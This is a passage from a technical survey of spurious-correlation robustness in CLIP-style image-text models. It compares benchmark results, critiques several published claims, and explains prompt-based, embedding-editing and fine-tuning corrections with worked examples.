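Sarridis and colleagues credit "curation alone" with a gain of 25 points on UrbanCars. In their comparison, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, average 78.7% on the worst group, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the paper describes as unfiltered, average 54.1%. But the two sets of models differ in more than filtering. DFNDR-2B comes from the MobileCLIP2 project, which has its own compact architectures and adds distillation, in which a model also learns from the outputs of stronger models.

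Other averages from the same study undercut the claim:

| Training dataset | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B (filtered, with distillation) | 78.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| DFN-5B (filtered) | 83.4 | 86.2 | 77.0 |
| DFN-2B (filtered) | 79.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| LAION-2B (loosely filtered) | 71.8 | 76.0 | 62.2 |
| DataComp-1B (filtered) | 77.3 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
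| CommonPool-1B (unfiltered) | 54.0 | 52.7 | 62.0 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B (unfiltered) | 75.0 | 77.7 | 54.1 |

DFN-2B is filtered and about the same size as DFNDR-2B, yet models trained on it score 16 points lower, no better than those trained on LAION-2B. Models trained on DataComp-1B beat those trained on CommonPool-1B by more than 20 points on ImageNet and CelebA but tie with them on UrbanCars. Distillation can't fully explain the gain either, because the first MobileCLIP models also used it and average 60.6%. None of these comparisons holds the architecture fixed, so they don't show that filtering is useless, but they do show that the 25 points come from several changes together.

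### Patch size and resolution

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, so an image has (image size ÷ patch size)² tokens. At 224 pixels, 16-pixel patches give 196 tokens and 32-pixel patches give 49. In UrbanCars, the square around the car takes up half the image's width and half its height, so it gets about 49 tokens with 16-pixel patches and 12 with 32-pixel patches.

In seven matched comparisons, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points and raised it on CelebA by an average of 1.6. UrbanCars accuracy fell in six of the seven comparisons. The exception, DataComp, is also the only pair in which the 32-pixel model did better on ImageNet, so those two models probably differ in something besides patch size.

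Raising the resolution had a smaller and less regular effect, with scores rising 3.39 points on UrbanCars and falling 0.33 on CelebA over 25 comparisons. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the extra spatial detail helps, but that can't explain gains on UrbanCars above 256 pixels, because its images are only 256 pixels wide and enlarging them adds tokens but no detail. For the base-size SigLIP 2, the score falls from 83.2% at 224 pixels to 77.6% at 512. There is a modest case for preferring finer patches, but using a higher resolution needs a test on the actual task.

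### Why CounterAnimal favours larger models

By contrast, Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that larger CLIP models were more robust and that more data alone didn't help. Both studies tested CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, so their results for those models can be compared. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points.

| Architecture | CounterAnimal, hard photographs | CounterAnimal, drop | UrbanCars, worst group |
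|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 67.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 72.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.1 | 12.6 | 48.8 |
| ViT-g/14 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 70.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 78.4 |

The largest model beats the smallest on both tests. Results improve fairly steadily with model size on CounterAnimal but rise and fall on UrbanCars, where ViT-H/14 scores 24 points below the smaller ViT-L/14.

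The label sets probably explain much of that. CounterAnimal averages over 45 animals, each competing with 999 other classes, so a badly placed prompt for one animal barely changes the average. UrbanCars has only two classes, so a bias toward one affects every image. The cues also differ, since CounterAnimal varies only the background. Larger models also tend to do better on the UrbanCars images where only the background conflicts.

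Wang and colleagues' measure also makes large models look somewhat more robust than they are, because the drop shrinks as accuracy rises. Under the normal-distribution assumption used earlier for CounterAnimal, a ViT-bigG/14 as sensitive to backgrounds as the ViT-B/16 would drop about 14.5 points, compared with 20 for the ViT-B/16. The ViT-bigG/14 actually drops 10.6 points, so a bit less than half of the improvement is evidence of greater robustness.

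Wang and colleagues and Sarridis and colleagues disagree less about training data than they appear to. Wang and colleagues compared only datasets of at least 400 million pairs. For a ViT-B/16, replacing LAION-400M with the five times larger LAION-2B reduced the drop on CounterAnimal by only 0.9 points. In Sarridis and colleagues' figures, the same change raises worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 66.4% to 67.2%, a difference of one image.

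### Pruning a chosen model

Token pruning can reduce the compute needed to run a chosen checkpoint by discarding some of the image's patches. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) halved the tokens of a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B and measured worst-group accuracy on eight datasets.

Five standard methods for pruning image patches changed worst-group accuracy by between −7.1% and +2.3% on average, relative to the full model. FastV, which drops the patches that receive little attention, was among the best. Average accuracy is not a reliable guide to these changes, since PatchRank raised it from 79.9% to 80.8% while lowering worst-group accuracy by 5.2%. Keeping only the patches most similar to the text prompt lowered worst-group accuracy far more, by 36.7% on average.

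Zawish and Davy also tried blacking out the presumed background before pruning. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | Full model | FastV | Masking and pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 |
| UrbanCars | 22.8 | 26.2 | 40.3 |
| CelebA | 79.6 | 75.6 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |

Masking helps when the background misleads the model, but it does serious harm in other cases. Zawish and Davy predict which will happen by checking whether the background patches are more similar than the object's patches to a general prompt, such as "a photo of a bird". They report that this check is right on seven of the eight datasets.

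However, the check looks circular, because the way they define the object determines the result. Where they expect the background to be the spurious feature, they define the object as the cluster of patches *least* similar to the prompt, and for datasets such as CelebA they reverse the rule. Consistent with this, each dataset's result has the same sign for all six CLIP models they tested. The check mainly reflects their expectation about the dataset, and using FastV on every dataset did slightly better on average than following the check (51.1% against 49.4%).

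Their UrbanCars baseline of 22.8% is also 50 points below the 72.8% that Sarridis and colleagues report for what appears to be the same checkpoint. Its average accuracy was 51.2%, close to chance, so the model hardly distinguished the two kinds of car in this set-up. The most likely reason for the gap is that the prompts were different. The test images may also differ, since no whole number of images out of 125 gives 22.8%.

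### A selection procedure

Given all this, it makes sense to use published results to draw up a shortlist and to let a test on the intended task decide:

1. Use ImageNet accuracy and running cost only to rule models out. Among models within about two points of each other on ImageNet, worst-group scores on UrbanCars run from 31.2% to 86.4%.
2. Include several sizes and training datasets in the shortlist, with at least one base-size model.
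3. Collect test images for every combination of class and suspected cue. About 250 per group give a margin of error of five points at 80% accuracy.
4. Fix the prompts, run every model on the same images and record the accuracy of every group. If one class does badly on all backgrounds, adjust the threshold on separate validation images before comparing models.
5. For two models on the same group, count the images that only the first gets right ($b$) and those that only the second gets right ($c$). The difference is unlikely to be chance if $|b-c|/\sqrt{b+c}$ is above about 2, provided that $b+c$ isn't tiny.
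6. Retest the leading two or three on fresh images, since the winner of a large comparison has usually had some luck.
7. Repeat the test after pruning or any other compression.

Six of the 194 models rank in the top 20 on both CelebA and UrbanCars, compared with about two expected by chance. These six are reasonable candidates for the shortlist.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
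|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400M/14, 384 pixels | WebLI | 83.1 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 79.2 | 87.2 | 83.2 |
| SigLIP SO400M/14, 378 pixels | WebLI | 83.1 | 88.3 | 81.6 |
| SigLIP SO400M/16, multilingual, 256 pixels | WebLI | 81.5 | 87.8 | 80.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 80.1 | 87.6 | 78.4 |

The order of the models in the table isn't important, because the top and bottom UrbanCars scores differ by only ten images. The SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 is the obvious first choice when computing power is limited. All six models are in the table because of their zero-shot performance, so anyone planning to train a linear probe would do better to compare probe results.

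## Correcting zero-shot predictions without training

After choosing a checkpoint, a user can still make its predictions more robust without updating any weights, by rewriting the prompts, editing the image, changing the embeddings or switching off part of the network. Some of these methods require no knowledge of the spurious feature, others require its name, and a few that are called "zero-shot" use images labelled with it.

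### Better prompts without naming the background

The simplest change is to use more specific class names. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced "waterbird" and "landbird" with the names of the species in CUB, and predicted the class of the species that best matched the image. With no other correction, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 83.6% on the worst Waterbirds group and its ResNet-50 scored 72.9%. With the generic names, published figures for ViT-L/14 range from 25.7% to 45.3%. Species names therefore probably explain much of why Ranasinghe and colleagues' figure of 70.1% was so high. This fix requires knowledge of birds but not of backgrounds. It has no obvious counterpart on CelebA, since "blond hair" has no well-known subtypes.

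*SAGE* keeps the class names and changes the words around them. For each image it tries all 80 of the general-purpose templates and computes a separation score for each one, which is the highest class similarity minus the lowest. It then classifies the image with the template that has the largest score. Some invented similarities for a duck in a forest show the procedure:

| Template | Waterbird | Landbird | Separation |
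|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a …" | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| "a close-up photo of a …" | 0.255 | 0.235 | 0.020 |
| "a photo of the large …" | 0.245 | 0.240 | 0.005 |

The rule selects the second template, so the prediction is "waterbird". Across five models, selecting templates this way raised mean worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.7% to 44.9% and mean average accuracy from 84.1% to 88.9%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 80.6%. A random template gets 40.1% on Waterbirds' worst group, so slightly more than half of that gain comes from the selection rule. For ResNet-50, the rule did worse than a random template (41.3% against 45.8%).

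I don't think the theory behind the rule holds up.

In *SAGE*'s proof, a biased prompt drives the correct class's probability towards zero, which would make the separation large, but the argument for the rule then assumes that a biased prompt brings the two probabilities close together. With two classes, the rule picks the template with the widest margin, and a template can have a wide margin because it responds strongly to a forest background. The evidence for the rule is empirical. On CelebA, templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models. *SAGE* needs no group labels to run, but its default of using one template per image is based on comparing worst-group accuracies on these same benchmarks.

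### Keeping the object and replacing the background

Segmentation requires the user to know where the core feature is, instead of what the spurious feature is. SegDebias, the method of Wu and Cai, works as follows:

1. The user names the part of the image that defines the classes, such as "bird" or "hair".
2. A detector that accepts text prompts draws a box around the bird, and a segmentation model traces its outline. For hair, a face-parsing model does this job.
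3. An optimiser changes the remaining pixels until their embedding is equally similar to every class prompt, to within 0.001.
4. The original object goes back into the altered background, and CLIP classifies the result.

If $b$ is the image without the object and $\delta$ is the change to the background pixels, the third step amounts to

$$
\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(f(b+\delta),g(p_i)\big)-\cos\big(f(b+\delta),g(p_j)\big)\Big]^2
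$$

No weights change, but the optimiser needs access to the encoder's gradients for every image.

On Waterbirds, SegDebias raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 45.3% to 71.6% and its average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.2%. Blanking out the background gave a worst-group accuracy of only 56.5%, and pasting the bird onto random noise gave 64.3%. Wu and Cai point out that an unoptimised filling around the bird can itself favour one class. The smaller models gained less and lost average accuracy. ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4%, while its average fell from 79.8% to 74.8%.

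The masking method of Rubinstein and colleagues, described earlier, cuts out every object in the picture and then selects one cut-out to classify. With the species prompts, it raised ViT-L/14's score on the worst Waterbirds group from 83.6% to 96.0%, but this used the cut-out that gave the *true* class the highest probability, and identifying that cut-out requires labels. When the choice depended on how uncertain an ensemble of CLIP models was about each cut-out, the score was 86.8%, only about three points above the uncorrected model. Rubinstein and colleagues present the version with true labels as a test of the masks, not as a practical method. It's a fair test, since the dataset's own bird outlines gave a similar score of 96.7%.

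They also applied the masks to CounterAnimal, which gives an estimate of how much of the accuracy gap between its easy and hard photographs comes from the background. With only the cut-out animal visible, the gap for CLIP ViT-L/14 shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5, so more than half of it remained. For a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, the gap stayed at around 10 points.

Segmentation suits Waterbirds better than CelebA, because the cue in Waterbirds lies outside the bird, while the hair in CelebA still hints at gender after SegDebias has neutralised the face and clothing. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA still rose from 72.8% to 81.6%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.1%. Without accuracies for all four groups, it's hard to say how much of this came from hiding gender and how much from a shift in the threshold between "blond" and "dark".

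### Removing a direction that a language model suggests

RoboShot, which Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, delegates the guess about the spurious feature to a language model. It asks the model to list the "biased/spurious differences" between the classes. For Waterbirds, an answer might be "water background" and "land background". CLIP's text encoder embeds the two phrases, and their difference, scaled to length one, is a harmful direction $v$. A second question about the true visual differences, such as a long or short beak, gives a helpful direction $u$ in the same way. RoboShot removes the image embedding's component along $v$ and then doubles its component along $u$:

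$$
x\leftarrow x-\frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v,\qquad x\leftarrow x+\frac{x\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u
$$

With several answers, it first converts each set of directions into an orthogonal basis.

Adila and colleagues illustrate the removal step in two dimensions. The first coordinate is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for a landbird and negative for a waterbird. A landbird on water is $(0.7, 0.3)$. The landbird prompt is $(-0.4, 0.6)$, with a negative first coordinate because its embedding also partly encodes land. The waterbird prompt is the negative of this vector, so the model predicts "landbird" when the score on the landbird prompt is positive. The table extends their example to all four groups and adds a second, worse harmful direction.

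| Image | Original score | After removing (0.9, 0.1) | After removing (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.46 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Landbird on water | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.10 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Waterbird on water | −0.46 | −0.24 | 0.04 |

The original model gets both mismatched groups wrong. Removing $(0.9, 0.1)$, which is nearly pure background, corrects them without introducing new errors. The direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ mixes water with waterbird, as the embedding of "water background" might well do. Removing it discards much of the information about the bird along with the water, and the model then gets both *matched* groups wrong.

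Something like this seems to happen in practice. Adila and colleagues found that the removal step generally helps mismatched images and hurts matched ones. The table lists their worst-group and average accuracy, in that order, in per cent.

| Model | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 / 80.7 | 54.4 / 83.0 | 72.7 / 80.1 | 80.5 / 84.8 |
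| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 / 88.7 | 45.2 / 79.9 | 74.3 / 80.6 | 82.6 / 85.5 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 / 72.0 | 41.0 / 50.9 | 77.2 / 81.8 | 83.4 / 86.3 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 / 90.1 | 54.8 / 78.5 | 79.7 / 82.3 | 77.2 / 86.0 |

(The paper's main table prints 82.0 for the first Waterbirds average after correction, but only the 83.0 in its appendix fits the reported gap.)

The clear failure is ALIGN on Waterbirds, where the correction lowers average accuracy to about chance. ALIGN's text encoder places the harmful and helpful phrases so close together that they are hard to tell apart. Using only the helpful directions would have raised worst-group accuracy to 56.4%, but a user without group labels could not know that in advance.

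RoboShot's results also depend on the language model. With ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% using ChatGPT's answers and between 32.4% and 39.9% using those of three other language models. On CelebA, answers from one of the three, Flan-T5, lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.7% to 68.2%. RoboShot uses no labels, but ChatGPT's answers may be better on Waterbirds than on a new task, because Waterbirds was already a well-known benchmark when ChatGPT was trained.

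### Corrections for a feature the user can name

A user who already suspects the background can name it in the prompt. For Waterbirds this gives four prompts, one for each pairing of bird and background, such as "a waterbird with a land background", and the model predicts the class named in the best match. In 2022, Zhang and Ré found that this raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 36.6% to 55.9% but lowered it on CelebA from 74.0% to 70.8%. Adila and colleagues also had mixed results on Waterbirds, where ViT-B/32 improved from 27.9% to 43.5%, but ViT-L/14 fell from 27.3% to 10.4% and ALIGN from 50.3% to 5.8%. The drops are possibly because "landbird with water background" and "waterbird with land background" contain almost the same words, so a text encoder that is insensitive to how words combine will barely distinguish them.

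A more reliable use of the name is to project it out of the class prompts. Chuang and colleagues proposed this in 2023, along with a calibrated version called Orth-Cali. In Wu and Cai's tests on ViT-L/14, Orth-Cali raised the worst group from 45.3% to 68.8% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 76.1% on CelebA. Projecting the text is closely related to projecting the images. If $P$ is the matrix that removes $v$, then

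$$
(Px)\cdot c = x\cdot(Pc)
$$

so removing a direction from every image has the same effect as removing it from every class prompt, apart from any rescaling of the prompts afterwards. RoboShot's boosting step has the same property. All of these methods therefore just choose new weights for a linear classifier on the same embeddings, as a linear probe does, but they use text instead of labelled images to choose them.

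TIE works differently. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, shift the image embeddings instead of projecting them. A shift of this kind has the form

$$
x' = x-\lambda_a v_a
$$

where $v_a$ is the text direction for background $a$ and $\lambda_a$ is the size of the shift. Every image with the same background moves by the same amount, so the differences between the birds survive. In the two-dimensional example, the mixed direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ ruined the projection. Images on water have an average component of 0.56 along it if half of them show landbirds. Shifting them by that amount, and images on land by the same amount the other way, puts all four groups on the correct side.

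For two classes, the shift changes the difference in similarity by

$$
-\lambda_a\,v_a\cdot(c_1-c_2)
$$

which is the same for every image with background $a$. This is equivalent to giving each background its own threshold. The invented model B from earlier, which relied on the background, had a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% that no single threshold could improve. With one threshold for water and another for land, all four of its groups would reach 89.4%.

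TIE requires each image's background, which it takes from labels on the test images. A variant, TIE\*, estimates the background by comparing the image with prompts for the two backgrounds. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Waterbirds. For ViT-L/14, TIE raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 78.8%, and TIE\* raised it to 61.6%. For ResNet-50, TIE raised it from 35.4% to 53.0%, but TIE\* lowered it slightly, to 34.1%.

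Spurious signals can also be removed inside the network. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, which gather information from different patches and add their outputs to a running total. Apart from a final normalisation, the image embedding is therefore a sum of contributions from the heads and the network's other blocks. If one head's output varies with the scenery but not with the bird, replacing that output with a constant, or ablating the head, removes the scenery signal. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Locate-Then-Correct, which ablates heads that carry spurious associations and strengthens useful features in heads relevant to the task. As with RoboShot's directions, success depends on how cleanly the spurious and useful features are separated, because ablating a head that responds to both the lake and the duck also removes some information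 about the duck.

### Group labels in methods called zero-shot

The method with the highest scores in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds is their own, Density-Aware Translation (DAT). It starts with a reference set of images from each group, and scores a new image against each group by

$$
\tilde{s}_{y,a}=\frac{s_{y,a}}{(D_{y,a}+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}}
$$

Here $s_{y,a}$ is the similarity to the group's prompt, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $D_{y,a}$ measures how isolated the image is from the group's reference images. DAT computes $D_{y,a}$ by comparing the distance from the image to its tenth-nearest reference image with the same distance for the image's neighbours. It then predicts the class with the highest score, counting both the separate group scores and an average for each class.

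On Waterbirds the reference sets contain 56 images per group, so DAT uses 224 training images with both class and background labels. These include every training image of a waterbird on land. DAT uses $\lambda=10$ for Waterbirds, so if an image is 10% more isolated from one group than from another, its score for the first group is divided by an extra factor of about 2.6. Similarities to the different prompts usually differ by only a few per cent, so the labelled images largely determine the prediction. DAT thus resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier more than a zero-shot one. The variant DAT\* infers the backgrounds from prompts, but its reference sets still depend on class labels.

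Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that DAT counts as zero-shot because the model never trains on the target images, but this is also true of the encoder beneath any linear probe. Their point about competing methods is stronger, since TIE's public code uses embeddings of the training images to set the size of its shifts.

The table compares the methods on CLIP ViT-L/14. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. Each block has its own uncorrected baseline.

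| Source | Method | Knowledge of the spurious feature | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAGE* | Uncorrected | – | 27.6 / 88.6 | 74.0 / 80.5 |
| | SAGE | None | 47.8 / 90.2 | 83.9 / 85.7 |
| | RoboShot | A language model's guess | 48.1 / 79.8 | 82.2 / 85.3 |
| | TIE\* | Its name | 39.1 / 87.6 | 83.5 / 88.2 |
| Wu and Cai | Uncorrected | – | 45.3 / 84.4 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| | SegDebias | None, but the core region | 71.6 / 88.2 | 81.6 / 85.1 |
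| | Orth-Cali | Its name | 68.8 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 86.2 |
| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Uncorrected | – | 31.9 / 83.7 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| | Orth-Cali | Its name | 58.9 / 86.3 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| | TIE\* | Its name | 61.6 / 79.0 | 82.0 / 84.3 |
| | TIE | Labels on test images | 78.8 / 84.1 | 84.6 / 86.2 |
| | DAT | Labels on reference images | 83.3 / 89.6 | 84.9 / 86.5 |

Labels barely help on CelebA, where SAGE, which uses no information about gender, scores within about a point of DAT. They appear to help a great deal on Waterbirds, but the comparison is rough. TIE\* scores 61.6% in one block of the table and 39.1% in another, so differences in prompts and implementation can matter as much as the choice of method. None of the methods in the table clearly beats the 83.6% that Rubinstein and colleagues got using only species names.

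Training a probe is also worth considering for anyone who has 224 images with group labels. Deep feature reweighting reached 91.3% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group with a smaller CLIP model, though it used more than twice as many labelled images.

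## Fine-tuning methods that target CLIP's group gaps

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) works well on CLIP's embeddings, but it needs images from every group, each labeled with its group. Many real datasets have class labels but don't record which images belong to the rare groups. Several fine-tuning methods try to close CLIP's group gaps on such datasets.

The engineer first has to decide how much of the model to change. Training a small module on frozen embeddings takes little computing power and leaves the encoder intact for other tasks, but the module can only rearrange information already in the embeddings. Changing the encoder can make the embeddings less sensitive to the background, but it takes more computing power and can damage abilities that the engineer does not test. Ordinary training of the encoder helps only if the training set contains some images from the rare groups. When Zaazou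 and Thomas fitted a probe and then trained the whole CLIP ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 61.6% for a probe alone. With no birds on mismatched backgrounds in the training set, it was 23.8%, no better than the probe's 24.5%.

Methods that train without group labels often still use them for tuning. Zhang and Ré, for example, chose their adapters' settings using a validation set with group labels. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Anyone with those labels could train on the validation images directly, as DFR does, so DFR is a fairer baseline for such a method than an ordinary probe.

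### Contrastive adapters

An adapter takes an image embedding $u$ and returns a new one:

$$
f(u)=W_2^\top\max(0,\;W_1^\top u)
$$

The matrix $W_1$ compresses the embedding to 128 numbers, and $W_2$ expands it again. The model then compares the result with the class prompts, as in zero-shot classification. For CLIP's ResNet-50 this adds about 263,000 weights.

An ordinary adapter learns from class labels alone, by moving each training image towards the prompt for its class. Zhang and Ré noticed that this can leave two groups of the same class far apart, and that models with a low worst-group accuracy tend to have such a separation. Their contrastive adapter therefore also compares images with each other:

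1. Compute the embeddings of all training images once, and classify each image zero-shot.
2. Pick an anchor, an image that zero-shot classification gets wrong.
3. Pick $P$ positives, images of the same class that zero-shot classification gets right.
4. Pick hard negatives, the images of other classes whose original embeddings are closest to the anchor's.
5. Train the adapter to bring the anchor closer to the positives than to the negatives.
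6. Alongside this, keep training on the class prompts, repeating the misclassified images until they make up half of each batch.

With all adapted embeddings scaled to length one, the loss for an anchor $u$ with positives $p$ and negatives $m$ is

$$
\ell(u)=-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}}{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}+\sum_{m}e^{f(u)\cdot f(m)/\tau}}
$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose the anchor is a duck in a forest, the only positive is a duck on a lake, and the only negative is a sparrow in a forest. If the anchor has a similarity of 0.5 to the other duck and 0.7 to the sparrow, then with $\tau=0.1$ the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Swapping the two similarities lowers the loss to 0.13. The ducks share a class and the forest pictures share a background, so the adapter can lower the loss by giving the background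 less influence. CLIP's original training loss contains no such comparison.

The table shows Zhang and Ré's results as worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. The "repeated errors" row is a linear classifier trained on data that repeats the examples the zero-shot classifier got wrong, to balance them against those it got right.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
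|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 49.8 / 91.0 | 85.6 / 88.6 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 80.0 / 87.4 |
| Repeated errors | 51.3 / 92.4 | 89.6 / 91.8 | 65.9 / 96.1 | 83.7 / 91.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |

The contrastive adapter has the best worst-group accuracy in every column. On CelebA, a linear classifier trained on repeated errors does almost as well, so balancing the data probably accounts for most of the improvement there. On Waterbirds, the adapter is more than 20 points ahead, which could be partly because it is more flexible than a linear classifier.

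WiSE-FT is simpler. It mixes the zero-shot classifier's weights with those of a trained one:

$$
W=(1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{zero-shot}}+\alpha\,W_{\text{trained}}
$$

With ResNet-50 on CelebA, the mixture scores 85.6% on the worst group, compared with 74.0% for the zero-shot classifier and 11.9% for the trained probe. The zero-shot classifier and the probe probably make opposite mistakes. Judging from its scores, the zero-shot classifier labels at least a sixth of non-blond people as blond, while the probe misclassifies most people in its worst group, presumably blond men. Averaging the two gives a better threshold. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the mixture scores the same as the probe, so mixing in the zero-shot weights did not help.

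Contrastive adapters also work with little data. With 100 training images from Waterbirds, one of them from the smallest group, Zhang and Ré's adapter beat zero-shot classification by 20.8 points on the worst group. But on BREEDS Living-17, where the groups are animal subtypes of similar size, an ordinary adapter on ResNet-50 outscored the contrastive one, 70.7% to 62.0%.

### When zero-shot errors are a poor guide

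The method assumes that zero-shot mistakes mostly mark images whose background conflicts with their class. Group accuracies from Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, suggest that this depends on the checkpoint. They tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models on Waterbirds:

| Model | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
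|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.4 | 44.9 | 59.0 | 91.6 |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 99.3 | 90.2 | 34.0 | 55.6 |

The ResNet-50 does well only when the bird matches its background. The ViT-L/14 misses many waterbirds on both backgrounds, which suggests that its threshold is also misplaced. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, moving the threshold would raise worst-group accuracy from 34% to about 67% for the ViT-L/14, but only from 45% to about 52% for the ResNet-50. A large gain over zero-shot accuracy is therefore less impressive on the ViT than on the ResNet.

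It also affects the choice of anchors. If the ViT's error rates held on the training set, it would misclassify about 506 waterbirds, only 37 of them on land. Most of the waterbird anchors would then come from the common group, waterbirds on water, so comparing them with correctly classified waterbirds would reveal little about the effect of backgrounds.

### Recalibration around class centres

*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues) introduces contrastive feature recalibration, which changes only CLIP's projection, the final layer that maps image features into the space shared with text. The method first trains the projection with class labels and collects the training images it still gets wrong. It then starts again from the original model and trains the projection to move the features of those images towards the centre of their class and away from images of other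 classes.

The true centre of a class is unknown, and an average over all its images would include badly placed ones. You and colleagues estimate it from correctly classified images, updating the estimate as training proceeds:

$$
c_y\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,c_y+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{v\in P}f(v)
$$

Here $P$ is a random batch of correctly classified images from class $y$, $f(v)$ is the projected feature of an image, and $\gamma$ controls how fast the centre moves. The contrastive loss has the same form as the adapter's, with the centre added to the positives. A second loss covers the whole training set, because the set of difficult images can be so small that the model overfits to it. Removing this second loss lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.9% to 69.7% with ResNet-50.

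You et al. also compared random negatives with negatives chosen for their similarity to the anchor. Random negatives did slightly better (76.9% against 76.6%), so searching for hard negatives may not be worthwhile, at least in this method. You et al. suggest that hard negatives might need larger batches to help.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

A better way to find the rare images is to train a classifier that relies on the background as heavily as possible, and then look at its mistakes. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, build one by removing the class prompts from the image embeddings. If the rows of $Z$ are the prompt embeddings, the matrix

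$$
\Pi=I-Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z
$$

deletes the part of an image embedding that lies along them. A linear classifier trained on what is left has lost much of the direct evidence about the class, so it leans on whatever else predicts the label. Zhu and colleagues prove for linear regression that the weight on a spurious feature rises if that feature is positively correlated with the core information removed. The prompt "waterbird" also points partly towards water, so the projection must remove some of the background too, which the proof doesn't cover.

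In practice, the biased classifier's mistakes identify the worst group better than zero-shot mistakes do. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, they include 80.4% of the worst group in the training set, compared with 46.4% for zero-shot mistakes. These percentages are consistent with 45 and 26 of the 56 waterbirds on land. That group makes up 44.3% of the biased classifier's mistakes and 15.6% of the zero-shot mistakes.

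Each class now has two inferred groups, the images that the biased classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. In the second step, a new linear probe on the full embeddings learns to predict the inferred group. Its loss for an image $x$ in group $g$ is

$$
\ell(x,g)=-\log\frac{e^{h_g(x)+\tau\ln\beta_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{h_{g'}(x)+\tau\ln\beta_{g'}}}
$$

where $h_g$ is the probe's score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training set. The strength of the correction is $\tau$, which is unrelated to the $\tau$ in the adapter's loss. The added term gives common groups a head start during training. Landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 62 to 1, for instance, so with $\tau=1$ and the true groups their head start would be $\ln 62\approx4.1$. The probe doesn't have to learn that difference in frequency, and it makes its predictions without the head start.

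The last step adds up the weight vectors of the groups in each class, which leaves an ordinary classifier with one weight vector per class. Suppose the bird contributes 1 point to each group's score and the background 2 points, with a plus sign when they fit the group and a minus sign when they don't. For a duck in a forest, the scores are:

| Group | From the bird | From the background | Score |
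|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | +2 | 3 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | +2 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The waterbird groups add up to 2 and the landbird groups to −2. The background has cancelled out and the prediction is correct.

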